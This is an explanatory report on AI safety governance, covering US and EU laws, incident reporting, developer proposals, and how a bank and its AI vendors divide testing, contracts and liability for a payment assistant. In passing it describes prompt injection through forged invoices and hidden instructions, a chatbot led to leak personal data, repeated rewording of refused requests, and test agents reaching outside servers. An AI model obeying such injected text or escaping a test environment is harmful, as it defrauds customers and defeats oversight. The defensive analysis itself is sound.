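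The law therefore punishes a developer that breaks its own rules more readily than one that writes weak rules. If A promises in its framework to test its safeguards with 100 hours of red-teaming before each release, it commits a violation by stopping at 50, while a rival that promises and completes only 20 hours complies.

The law's defenders consider this a sensible start. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes a dilemma for lawmakers, who may lock in rules that don't work if they act early but leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards but requires them to disclose the evidence, so that lawmakers can base later laws on it instead of guessing. The report acknowledges that California still has to settle how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort through incident reports.

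In September 2026 California passed two laws on AI evaluators. According to Jefferson Public Radio, one sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which employ evaluators, and the other creates a registry of evaluators. The governor also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether evaluators should work inside the leading companies and whether the state should define an adequate AI audit. California therefore began regulating auditors before it had defined an adequate audit. That order could still be useful, since experienced auditors can help write the definition, but an evaluator's place on the registry doesn't prove that a particular test was done well.

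New York and Illinois built on SB 53. Tam's *United States* lists New York's RAISE Act as taking effect in January 2027 and Illinois's annual independent audits as starting in 2028. California's law doesn't require such audits, but they check compliance, so an auditor could confirm that A did the 20 hours of red-teaming it promised without assessing whether 20 hours was enough. Tam also recommends that companies that use frontier models review their contracts with developers for new safety and reporting duties. The bank could use that review to ask A for the test results behind its published framework.

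### Deadlines for reporting incidents

| Rule | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure or widespread harm, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents |
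| Federal draft of June 2026 (proposal) | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | 15 days |

The reporting deadline generally runs from when the company learns of the incident. If the bank's rules worked this way, a fraud that a customer reported after six days might not reach the regulator until day 21. A company with poor monitoring gets more time, and one that never notices an incident never has to report it. Regulators should therefore ask for the dates of both the failure and its discovery, to see how long detection took.

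In incident-reporting laws, definitions matter more than deadlines. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a 2022 American law on reporting cyberattacks still has no settled definition of a reportable incident. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, has a larger gap. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that a reportable incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and must involve a system offered to others. The break-in began during a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

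The exception has a reasonable purpose, because without it developers would have to report every jailbreak their own testers found. A better rule would exempt a failure only while its effects stay inside the test. Under that rule, OpenAI would have lost the exemption when its agents reached someone else's servers.

None of these deadlines would apply to the roofer's forged invoice. SB 53, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. If A's model started paying forged invoices at hundreds of banks, each bank might see a handful of ordinary frauds, and A might have no duty under these rules to tell any bank about the frauds at the others.

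### Bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none had passed as of early December.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The version introduced in July would let a new official license independent organisations to assess developers. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. The revised bill still has no binding federal safety standards, so assessors would have no common standard for deciding whether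 a developer passes. The bank only uses other companies' AI, and such companies would have the lightest duties under the July version, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

The main dispute over FRONTIER was about state regulation. An earlier draft, from June, required audits every six months, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* puts its penalties at up to $1 million a day. The draft also barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop models. Unions, consumer groups and a House Democratic commission rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In November Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two lead sponsors, published a revised outline that would keep state laws with stronger protections. The computer scientist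 Roman Yampolskiy had called the July bill a "positive step" in the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) because it recognised that frontier AI needs dedicated oversight.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, whereas under SB 53 the state has to show that a developer broke the rules. The regulator could refuse approval if the evidence were missing or poor. As in FRONTIER, private organisations would do the testing.

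The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government standards even before companies used them internally. "No industry gets to police itself," says Sara Jacobs, one of its sponsors (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, argues that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide release. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three but object that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. At the pace of 2026, a developer could release several generations of models in that time. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but using them well would require the evidence that the later measures are meant to produce.

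Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), which improves the bills' chances. But Trump opposes rules that might slow the industry, and *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) predicts that the bills will be hard to pass. In the same article, Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for every frontier developer, says waiting is risky because models become harder for outsiders to oversee as they grow more powerful.

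### What the developers propose

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposed a yearly outside audit and a mandatory pre-release evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI would examine the safeguards as well as the model. It could recommend changes but not stop a release, and if CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI argued that a new agency should take on duties gradually and that developers should remain responsible for their own decisions. It also wanted the federal rules to replace state laws on the same risks.

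Khan's critique, which shares the blueprint's title, focuses on whether the plan could work. Evaluations with a deadline depend on the agency's capacity to finish them. If developers released 25 advanced models in a year and CAISI could finish only 10 evaluations on time, 15 models would come out without one. The proposed audit would check whether a developer followed its own framework, but not whether its public report was complete or what it had blacked out. If Congress cancelled the state laws before CAISI had working test methods, there would be no effective rules for a time.

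Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed an industry standards body in July 2026. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) compares the idea to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine them. The Trump administration was considering something similar that month, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Such a body could update its tests faster than Congress can amend a law. In Rubio-Licht's article, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that outside testing could become a "checkbox exercise" without measurement standards, a duty to fix what testers find and a clear division of responsibilities.

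Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and government power to block risky training. He also proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Evaluators could use that time to test the stronger model's safeguards, whereas under OpenAI's plan a late evaluation would not delay anything.

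### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which is when regulated companies shape the rules for their own benefit.

Audit costs are one way that rules could shut out start-ups. If an audit costs $1 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue spends 0.2% of it on audits, while a start-up with $5 million would spend 20%. SB 53 and the June draft avoid much of this problem by reserving their heaviest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. Khan complains that OpenAI's blueprint promises to protect small developers without saying where its threshold would be. Without a threshold, nobody can tell whether the plan would protect start-ups.

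Expertise is harder to deal with, because a regulator that has to keep updating its tests may depend on the companies that understand the models best. Khan notes that OpenAI wants CAISI and the developers it would assess to work out together how to measure AI's contribution to its own development. If B helped write the fraud test for all guards, it could benefit without cheating, because it would naturally suggest the kinds of forgery it already knew about, which its guard would already be good at catching.

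The charge of regulatory capture is weaker against the parts of Amodei's plan that would let the government stop Anthropic's own training. This doesn't settle Anthropic's motives, since a company can propose a rule that hurts its rivals more than itself. But lawmakers can judge a rule without knowing the company's motives, by asking who writes the test cases, who sets the pass mark and whether a small competitor could afford the test. Public consultation would help, as would government evaluators who can write tests without relying on a developer. Voluntary agreements don't avoid capture, because the companies write those rules alone.

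### Two banks that both comply

Suppose a law adopted the accord's wording and required every bank to hire an auditor to confirm that its payment assistant's safeguards were "operating as intended". Two banks each face 10 fraud attempts a day, which use forged invoices and average £500 each.

The first bank writes that its guard model screens every payment request. The auditor picks 60 payments at random, finds a verdict from the guard for each, and reports that the control is operating as intended. But half of the forged invoices get past all the bank's layers, and the bank loses about £2,500 a day. The auditor had no reason to look for this, because the bank made no claim about what the guard catches.

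The second bank states that its assistant will pay no more than 10% of forged invoices. Its auditor creates 300 new forged invoices, runs them through the whole assistant and finds that it pays 18, or 6%. The 95% confidence interval is about 4% to 9%, which is below the 10% limit, so the auditor also reports that the safeguards are operating as intended. This bank loses about £300 a day.

Both boards receive a clean report. If the second bank had made a more ambitious promise of 5%, it would have failed its audit, while the first bank, with more than eight times the losses, would still have passed. A law like this therefore gives companies a reason to promise little.

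Disclosure rules like SB 53's would not distinguish between the two banks either, since each one followed what it had published. A rule like Article 9 of the EU AI Act would do better, because the first bank would have to choose a threshold and defend it as appropriate. It could still choose a weak one, such as a 60% miss rate, and regulators might not object.

### Why there is no legal pass mark

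Lawmakers could try to solve this by defining their terms. The draft that preceded FRONTIER included "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among its defined terms, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. But a definition only helps if it leads to a test that gives similar results when different people run it. Khan finds no agreed method for measuring loss of control, or even a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Several of the blueprint's duties depend on the term "severe risk", which has no definition.

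Fraud is easier to measure than rarer failures because banks see it every day. A regulator could require every payment assistant to let through no more than 5% of forged invoices, but the result would depend on which forgeries were tested. Suppose an assistant pays 2% of crude forgeries and 60% of expert ones. If one forgery in 20 were expert, it would let through 4.9% overall and pass. If one in 10 were expert, it would let through 7.8% and fail. The law would therefore need to specify the mix of forgeries, how hard the testers try and how many legitimate payments the assistant may block.

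A fixed threshold also gives companies a reason to tune their products to the test. The regulator would have to keep its invoices out of B's training data, but B could still pass by luck if it could retake the test. Suppose B makes 20 versions of a guard, each with a true miss rate of 7%, and has each one tested on 300 fresh invoices. A version passes if it misses no more than 15. Each has about a 10% chance of passing, so B has nearly a 90% chance that at least one will. The regulator could prevent this by limiting the number of attempts, counting failed ones, and retesting any version that passes on new invoices.

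Thresholds that decide which companies a law covers have a similar weakness. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. A developer that trains more efficiently could build a more capable model with fewer operations and fall outside the law.

For now, lawmakers could require an outsider to test the whole system and publish the results, without setting a pass mark. Customers and regulators could then compare the first bank's 50% with the second bank's 6%. After a few years of such reports, a regulator would have the data to choose a limit.

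Publishing test results can help criminals as well as auditors. The bank's own test record, for example, shows that nobody tested the guard against account takeover, which an auditor needs to know but a thief could exploit. OpenAI's blueprint would let developers redact information to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information. Khan considers these exceptions broad enough to cover almost anything. She proposes that developers file a complete version confidentially with a regulator, who could check what the public version leaves out. B could publish its miss rate, the date of the test and the number of cases, and send the invoices that got through only to the regulator and the banks that use its guard. It could publish those invoices as well once a retest showed that the guard now catches them.

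## Dividing safety duties among vendors before deployment

Before customers start using the assistant, the bank can agree with A, B and C on who will test each layer, who will act on alerts and who must hear about changes. It doesn't have to wait for lawmakers to choose a limit. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, recommends dividing accountability before deployment instead of working it out after an incident, when each company has a reason to blame the others.

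### The problem of many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum later applied the idea to computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) quotes her observation that the most obvious cause of an accident is often far removed from the decisions that led to it. Clerk 12 approved the roofer's forged invoice, but somebody at C had decided that clerks would see only a summary, and somebody else had let a wrong entry into the customer database.

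If all those people worked for one company, its managers could at least question them. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that software increasingly comes from several companies that pass data to one another. Each company can see only part of the chain, a limit they call the accountability horizon. A doesn't know how the bank's customers use its model, and the bank doesn't know how A trained it. A review of their paper, published on the legal scholarship site Jotwell, points out that most proposed rules assume some company controls the whole system, when often none does.

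Each company may assume that another does the testing. Company A, which made the model, might leave testing for forged invoices to the bank because the bank knows its own business, while the bank might assume that A, as the model's maker, had already tested for them. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), an analysis for the Ada Lovelace Institute, cites interviews with 27 AI practitioners who acknowledged possible harms but thought somebody else should address them. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor records let each company plausibly blame another.

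Even when companies are honest, a warning about a risk may never reach the user. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons: a supplier keeps the risk confidential, a supplier doesn't know that it has created the risk, or the risk appears only when several parts run together. A duty to disclose helps only with confidential risks. Somebody has to test each part to find risks its supplier doesn't know about, and test the assembled assistant to find risks that come from the combination.

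It is unclear how often duties fall between companies in this way. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that researchers have done little to document how companies in these chains work together.

### How much each company should carry

BSA, a trade group for software companies, wants each company's duties to match its role. In BSA's *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, developers are responsible for the design and training of their models. Integrators know what they changed, while deployers see how people use the system, receive complaints and can arrange human oversight. BSA warns against giving companies duties over things they don't control. It compares its approach to privacy law, which treats a company that decides how to use personal data differently from one that only processes the data on another company's behalf.

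BSA is right that no single company knows enough to do all the testing. But a company can partly choose how much it knows. B could avoid learning its miss rate on forged invoices by never asking the bank for its list of frauds. If duties covered only what a company already knows, B would have no duty to find out.

Others would put more of the burden on developers. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, bases duties on who controls the AI, who benefits from it, and who can foresee and prevent harm. Under this approach, developers would have to document their models and make them safe, because they control the training and the built-in safeguards. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly argues that naming a downstream company as the system's owner does not make that company responsible for layers it can't control.

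It is also cheaper for the developer to do the testing. If 200 banks each paid £20,000 to test A's model against instructions hidden in invoices, they would spend £4 million on much the same test. A could run it once and send everyone the results. But A can't test the model with every bank's prompts, payment limits and customers, so its results could replace only part of each bank's own testing.

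Both sides tie duties to control and knowledge. They mainly disagree about companies that lack information. BSA treats the lack as a reason to limit a company's duties, while Teichmann's principles could require the company to obtain the information if it is capable of doing so and profits from the system. The second approach is safer for the bank, because B can ask for confirmed frauds far more easily than the bank can build a guard.

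In Singapore, AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) borrows its approach to dividing safety duties from cloud computing, where the host typically secures the servers and the customer secures its own data and accounts. Singapore's digital ministry later announced a framework for agents in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

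Under the agent framework from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the deployer remains accountable for what its agents do. The deployer should set out each supplier's obligations in a contract and ask for features such as logs of the agent's tool use. If it can't get them, it should look for another supplier or limit what the agent may do. IMDA gives the example of the drug company MSD, which by default restricts agents built into vendors' products to working within those products. The vendors have tested their agents there, but may not have tested them across other companies' systems.

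Holding a bank responsible for AI failures gives a defrauded customer one company to complain to, but it also gives the bank a duty that it can't fulfil without its suppliers' help. Norhashim, in *AI Governance Roundtable #1*, reports that banks have started negotiating specific terms with developers because regulators hold banks directly responsible for these failures. A small firm with few developers to choose from may have to accept whatever terms they offer.

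The cloud comparison also has a technical weakness, because replacing a server normally leaves a customer's software working as before, while replacing a model can change which invoices the assistant pays. Participants in the Singapore roundtable discussed whether a developer is more like a supplier of raw materials or a maker of components. A is closer to a component maker because it deliberately trained its model to refuse certain requests, and those refusals affect how the bank's product behaves.

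The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), develops the cloud approach in the most detail. Its main rule is that each activity should have exactly one accountable party. In one example, an attacker uses prompt injection to make a chatbot reveal customers' personal data. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses; the cloud host, for isolating its customers from each other; the application developer, for input checks and limits on data access; and the deployer, for deciding which data the chatbot may use. Each company can fix its own part without waiting for agreement on a single party to blame.

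However, CoSAI doesn't always follow its own rule. For the most autonomous agents, the agent platform and the application developer share accountability. On some rented platforms, accountability is also "Shared" for documents that the AI retrieves, such as a forged invoice in a customer's inbox. CoSAI also makes "the AI model provider" accountable for content filtering, but the bank has two model providers, A and B.

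### The bank's responsibility table

The bank therefore needs its own table. Suppose its staff read all the contracts and write down whom each one makes responsible for each duty. Bold type marks duties with no owner or with two.

| Layer | Who sets the threshold? | Who can test it? | Who holds the logs? | Who must respond? | Who is told of changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | A | A, and C in a test copy | A | **Nobody** | C |
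| Guard model | **B and C** | B and the bank | B | **C and the bank** | **Nobody** |
| Permission limits | **C and the bank** | C | C | The bank | **Nobody** |
| Approval by hand | The bank | The bank | The bank | The bank | **Nobody** |
| All layers together | **Nobody** | C and the bank | **Nobody** | The bank | **Nobody** |

Vendor B ships the guard with a threshold of 0.80, and Vendor C can change it in the settings. Each thinks the other chose the threshold to suit the bank. The bank should choose it, because the bank bears the consequences of both missed frauds and false alarms. B should give the bank the rates of missed frauds and false alarms at several thresholds, and C should enter the bank's choice and not change it.

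When the guard raises an alert, C's software has to hold the payment immediately, and a clerk at the bank has to decide what to do with it. Listing these two jobs separately gives each one a single owner.

Both C and the bank need the power to lower the payment limits, since C may have to do so at three in the morning. Under the contract, either company could lower the limits, but only the bank could raise them.

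When A's model refuses to pay a suspicious invoice, nobody investigates. A criminal can reword the request and try again, so repeated refusals are a warning. C could alert the bank's fraud team after three refusals on one account in a day.

**Changes.** Whoever changes a layer tells the other companies first. This rule fills all four empty cells in the last column and applies to the bank too. If the bank stopped checking payments below £1,000 by hand, the guard would become more important for payments between £500 and £1,000, and B might recommend a stricter threshold. C should also pass A's notices on to the bank.

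For the layers together, the bank should set a target for the residual failure rate and keep the joined log. C should provide the test copy of the assistant.

The testing column shows which companies can test each layer, not which must, so a layer could go untested even though the column has no bold cells. B and the bank can both test the guard, for example, so each could leave it to the other. For each layer, the bank should name one company that must test it. The bank itself should test the assembled assistant.

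Even a complete table can be wrong. For example, the person B named for emergencies may have left the company. CoSAI recommends tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined incident, and tests of how vendors coordinate. The bank could also plant a forged invoice and check whether each owner performs its assigned duty.

### The evidence that should come with each part

Being named in a table doesn't give a company the information to do its job. When C buys B's guard and builds it into the assistant, the following should go with it to the bank:

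- **Version and settings.** The bank needs the exact version and threshold that B tested.
- **Test conditions.** These include the kinds of fraud, the number of independent cases, who wrote them, and whether the invoices were typed text or photographs. "Misses 3%" could otherwise mean 3% of malware requests.
- **Known misses.** If the guard often fails on handwritten invoices, the bank can send those to a clerk.
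- **Log access.** The bank needs to know which fields it can see, how long B keeps them, and how quickly B will hand them over after a fraud.
- **Notice of changes.** B might promise 30 days' notice of ordinary updates and same-day notice of urgent repairs.

C should pass on all of this. If it sends only "guard tested, results satisfactory", the bank can't judge whether the test covered fraud.

Many developers already publish a model card, which describes a model's training data, intended uses, performance and known failures. Brown recommends such documents, along with a way for users to report faults to the developer. Brown also wants developers to notify everyone who relies on a model when they change or withdraw it, and recommends saving dated copies of the system so that investigators can examine the version that caused harm.

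CoSAI's example list of minimum evidence is longer. Model providers supply model cards, red-team results, bias evaluations and records of their training data and software components. Cloud hosts supply a SOC 2 Type II report, a summary of penetration tests and commitments on incident response. These documents are worth having, but the list does not include a miss rate on tasks like the customer's.

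Evidence should travel in the other direction too, starting with the bank's confirmed frauds.

### Changes that make the evidence stale

B's test results don't cover a new version of B's guard. Other changes are harder to notice because they can happen without any supplier releasing a new version number.

One is a new system prompt, the written instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts. *Position is Power* (2025) notes that every company in a chain can add its own prompt, often without the others knowing, and that these additions can significantly change the model's behaviour. Suppose A tested its model with no system prompt. C then adds "complete payments without unnecessary questions", and the bank adds "treat regular suppliers as trusted". Each instruction is reasonable, but together they might make the model less likely to ask why the roofer's account number has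 changed. A's results are still correct for the model as A tested it, but they don't apply to the bank's assistant.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. If C fine-tunes A's model on 5,000 genuine invoices, all of which the bank paid, the model might learn that it should pay invoices. A can't check for this unless C shares the new model or its training data, so C should be responsible for retesting refusals.

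If A updates its model four times a year, and B's guard and C's prompt each change monthly, the assistant changes 28 times a year. A test record that the bank treats as valid for 90 days would be about seven changes out of date by the end. Whoever makes a change could rerun the fixed set of frauds and send the bank the results before the change takes effect. The bank would still need to run its own full test every few months, because changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together.

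Someone at the bank also has to watch for unannounced changes. In an example from IMDA, the accounting firm PwC Singapore gives this job to the team that builds its report-writing system rather than to the users.

### Duties between suppliers in the EU

The EU AI Act makes part of this exchange compulsory. Teichmann explains that Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give integrators the information they need to use the model and meet their own obligations. A would owe this information to C. If the finished product is high-risk, its provider must assess it and write instructions for use, and the deployer must follow those instructions, arrange human oversight and monitor performance.

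Article 25 also requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing on the information and technical access they will provide. Such an agreement would be useful for B's guard, but the bank's assistant is probably not high-risk, so B may not have to make one.

The law firm A&O Shearman warns in *AI and accountability* (2025) that a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system may become its provider and take on many more duties. A company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model may also become a provider, but it can then document only its own changes and rely on the original developer's documentation for the rest.

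Teichmann calls the threshold for fine-tuning one of the Act's most significant grey areas. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines offer a rough test based on whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. C's training on 5,000 invoices would use a tiny fraction of that. C could therefore change what A's model refuses without becoming its provider, and A's documentation would describe a model that the bank isn't using.

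### What vendor contracts promise

So the bank has to rely on contracts for most of the duties in its table. In *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, Mack used data from TermScout, a company that rates contracts, to compare AI vendors' contracts with those for other online software.

| Term | AI contracts | Other online software |
|---|---|---|
| Limits what the vendor may have to pay | 88% | 81% |
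| Limits what the customer may have to pay | 38% | 44% |
| Warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Commits the vendor to obey all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

Mack doesn't say how many AI contracts there were or how they were chosen, so the exact percentages may not hold for the whole market. But the gap in warranties is large, and it matters to the bank. If B documents a 3% miss rate but doesn't warrant that the guard matches its documentation, the bank may have no remedy when the real rate is 20%.

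Only 33% of the AI vendors offered an indemnity (a promise to cover another party's losses) against claims that their products infringe someone's intellectual property. This indemnity would not cover losses from a forged invoice. IAPP's *Contracting around AI* notes that such promises may depend on the customer following the product instructions exactly. Customers may also have to indemnify the vendor for claims arising from their own use of the AI.

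Standard online terms favour the vendor even more. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examined the terms of 86 tools and found that a substantial majority exclude warranties, rule out negligence claims and cap damages. Nearly all let the provider change the terms at any time. However, only 51% required arbitration, compared with 66% in an earlier study of other industries. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and Birhane, 2026) found that all six services it covered disclaimed any assurance of quality, even for paying customers. A bank can usually negotiate better terms, but a small business might sign these as they stand.

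Audit rights are also missing from most AI contract terms, according to TermScout's *What Buyers Actually Want to Know About Your AI Terms*, which gives no figures. An auditor who follows Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers* would check that the bank's contracts state its audit requirements for vendors. The contract with B would therefore need to give the bank the right to send test frauds to B's guard, see the verdicts and bring in an outside auditor.

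Morgan Lewis' *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* reports that sophisticated buyers now want performance-based warranties, audit rights and liability that depends on results, and that vendors are resisting some of these. National Law Review recommends that vendors accept responsibility for their own suppliers and pass the customer's requirements on to them.

C may be unable to do that. A&O Shearman calls the integrator's position the "squeezed middle", because customers may demand promises that the integrator can't get from the model's developer. If the bank wants 30 days' notice of changes and A gives C only seven, C can't honestly promise 30 unless it can keep the old model running. The bank should ask C to compare the two contracts line by line before signing.

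A cap on liability also affects how much a vendor will spend on safety. Suppose an update raises the guard's miss rate from 10% to 30%, and no other layer stops the extra payments. With 10 frauds a day averaging £500, the bank loses another £365,000 a year. If the contract caps B's liability at a year's fees of £60,000, the bank bears at least £305,000 of that, and may bear all of it if B never promised a miss rate. Apart from the risk of losing customers, B has little financial reason to spend more than £60,000 on preventing the failure.

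A contract can allow for chance, though vendors argue, according to Mack, that AI is too unpredictable for rigid warranties. B could promise to miss no more than 5% of forged invoices, and the bank could test this every quarter with 300 independent forged invoices that B hasn't seen. B would fail if the guard missed more than 22. A guard with a true miss rate of 5% would fail about 3% of these tests by chance, while one with a miss rate of 10% would fail about 93%. The contract would also need to limit false alarms. Mack suggests retraining the model or crediting the customer's bill as remedies for a failed test.

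If B refuses to make any such promise, the bank could buy a different guard, or follow IMDA's advice and narrow what the assistant may do, for example by letting it pay only people the customer has already confirmed in the bank's app.

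## Deciding who is liable when a layer fails and evidence is missing

The bank's contracts bind only the companies that signed them, so they don't settle what a customer can claim after losing money. A court has to decide that, and it needs the same test results and logs that the bank uses to check its layers.

Suppose the bank also has customers in the EU. One of them asks the assistant to pay a builder €100,000, but a criminal has forged the invoice. B's guard lets it through, A's model doesn't refuse it, C's limits hold the payment, and a clerk approves it after reading only a summary. In some countries, payment rules would require the bank to refund the customer regardless of who was at fault. Suppose no such rule applies here, and the customer sues all four companies.

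### The stages of a claim

The customer has to show that they were harmed, that a company was at fault or its product was defective, and that the fault or defect caused the harm. A company is at fault if it didn't take reasonable care. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, however careful its maker was. The court then divides the loss among the companies it holds liable.

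| Stage | Question | Record that would answer it | If the record is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Did €100,000 go to a criminal? | The bank's payment ledger | Rarely happens, since banks keep ledgers |
| Fault or defect | Did B release an update without testing it on forged invoices? | B's test records | B says it tested the update, and the customer can't contradict it |
| Causation | Would a properly tested guard have stopped this payment? | The invoice, the guard's score and a copy of the older version | Nobody can rerun the invoice |
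| Division | How much did each company contribute? | Logs joined by one identifier | Each company blames the others |

Causation is often the hardest stage, because the customer has to show what would have happened if the company had done its job. Suppose B's untested update raised the guard's miss rate on forged invoices from 10% to 30%, and the new version catches nothing that the old one missed. If $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the old and new miss rates, the share of missed frauds that the old version would have caught is

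$$\frac{m_1-m_0}{m_1}.$$

Here that is 20/30, or about 67%. English and American civil courts usually ask whether something is more likely than not, so 67% would be enough if every flagged fraud were stopped. But flagged payments go to a clerk. If clerks reject 70% of flagged frauds, the chance that the update caused the loss is only about 47%, and the claim against B fails. Every other customer's claim would fail on the same evidence, even though the update caused nearly half of their losses.

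Rerunning the invoice through the old guard would give the court much better evidence. If the old guard flags it, the chance that the update caused the loss rises to 70%. If the old guard also misses it, the update made no difference. B can run this test only if somebody kept the invoice and the old version of the guard.

### One loss under three rules

Suppose a court with complete records would assign 40% of the responsibility to B for the untested update, 30% to the bank for the hasty approval, 20% to C for showing the clerk only a summary, and 10% to A for not disclosing a known weakness.

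If the customer has to prove each company's fault, each company pays only for the part of the loss proved against it. If the companies pay by share, the customer has to show only that the assistant failed, and the court divides the whole loss among the companies. Under joint liability, the customer can collect the whole loss from any one liable company, which then has to recover the others' shares from them.

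The customer would receive these amounts.

| Rule | Complete records, everyone can pay | B's records are missing | B is bankrupt and pays 10% of what it owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of each company's fault | €100,000 | €60,000 | €64,000 |
| Payment by share | €100,000 | €100,000 | €64,000 |
| Joint liability | €100,000 | €100,000 | €100,000 |

Joint liability protects the customer best, but the customer still has to prove a case against at least one company. Here the record of the clerk's approval would probably be enough to prove the case against the bank.

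The bank would then face the customer's problem of proving who was at fault. After paying €100,000, it could recover €10,000 from A and €20,000 from C. With complete records, it would also recover €40,000 from B, leaving it with a loss of €30,000. If B's records were missing and the bank couldn't prove B's fault, it would lose €70,000. If B were bankrupt, the bank would lose €66,000, unless the law spread B's unpaid share across the other companies.

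B can therefore gain by having no records. It saves €40,000 if the customer or the bank has to prove that B was at fault. Even under payment by share, a court without B's records might charge each company €25,000, which would save B €15,000 and cost A an extra €15,000.

### The EU's product liability rules

The EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) imposes joint liability, and an injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. Software, including AI used over the internet, counts as a product, but free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside a business.

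The directive probably wouldn't help the customer who lost €100,000. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to personal property or data, but not purely financial loss. The bank couldn't use it for its own losses either, because the directive compensates only individuals.

Suppose instead that A, B and C build an assistant that advises patients about their medicines, and a wrong dose puts one of them in hospital. C is liable as the manufacturer, even if the defect was in a part it bought. A or B is liable too if its component was defective and made the assistant defective. A care company that sold the assistant under its own name would also count as a manufacturer. The patient can collect the full amount from any of the liable companies, and none of them can use a contract to reduce what it owes the patient.

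The purpose of B's guard is to prevent damage, like that of a smoke alarm, the directive's example of such a product. Courts must consider any failure to fulfil that purpose when judging whether the product is defective. A single miss doesn't prove a defect, because the test is how much safety the public is entitled to expect, and the directive doesn't specify a miss rate for that. B can also escape liability by proving the defect came from C's design or instructions, for example if C had told B to build the guard with a laxer threshold.

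The directive has several rules for missing evidence:

- A patient who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can get a court to order disclosure of relevant evidence that a company has. The order can require the company to compile a new document from its data, but must be proportionate and protect trade secrets.
- If the company doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that its product was defective. The court presumes the same if the product obviously malfunctioned or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. A product that lacks legally required logging breaks such a rule.
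- Once the patient has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the harm if the harm is typical of that defect.
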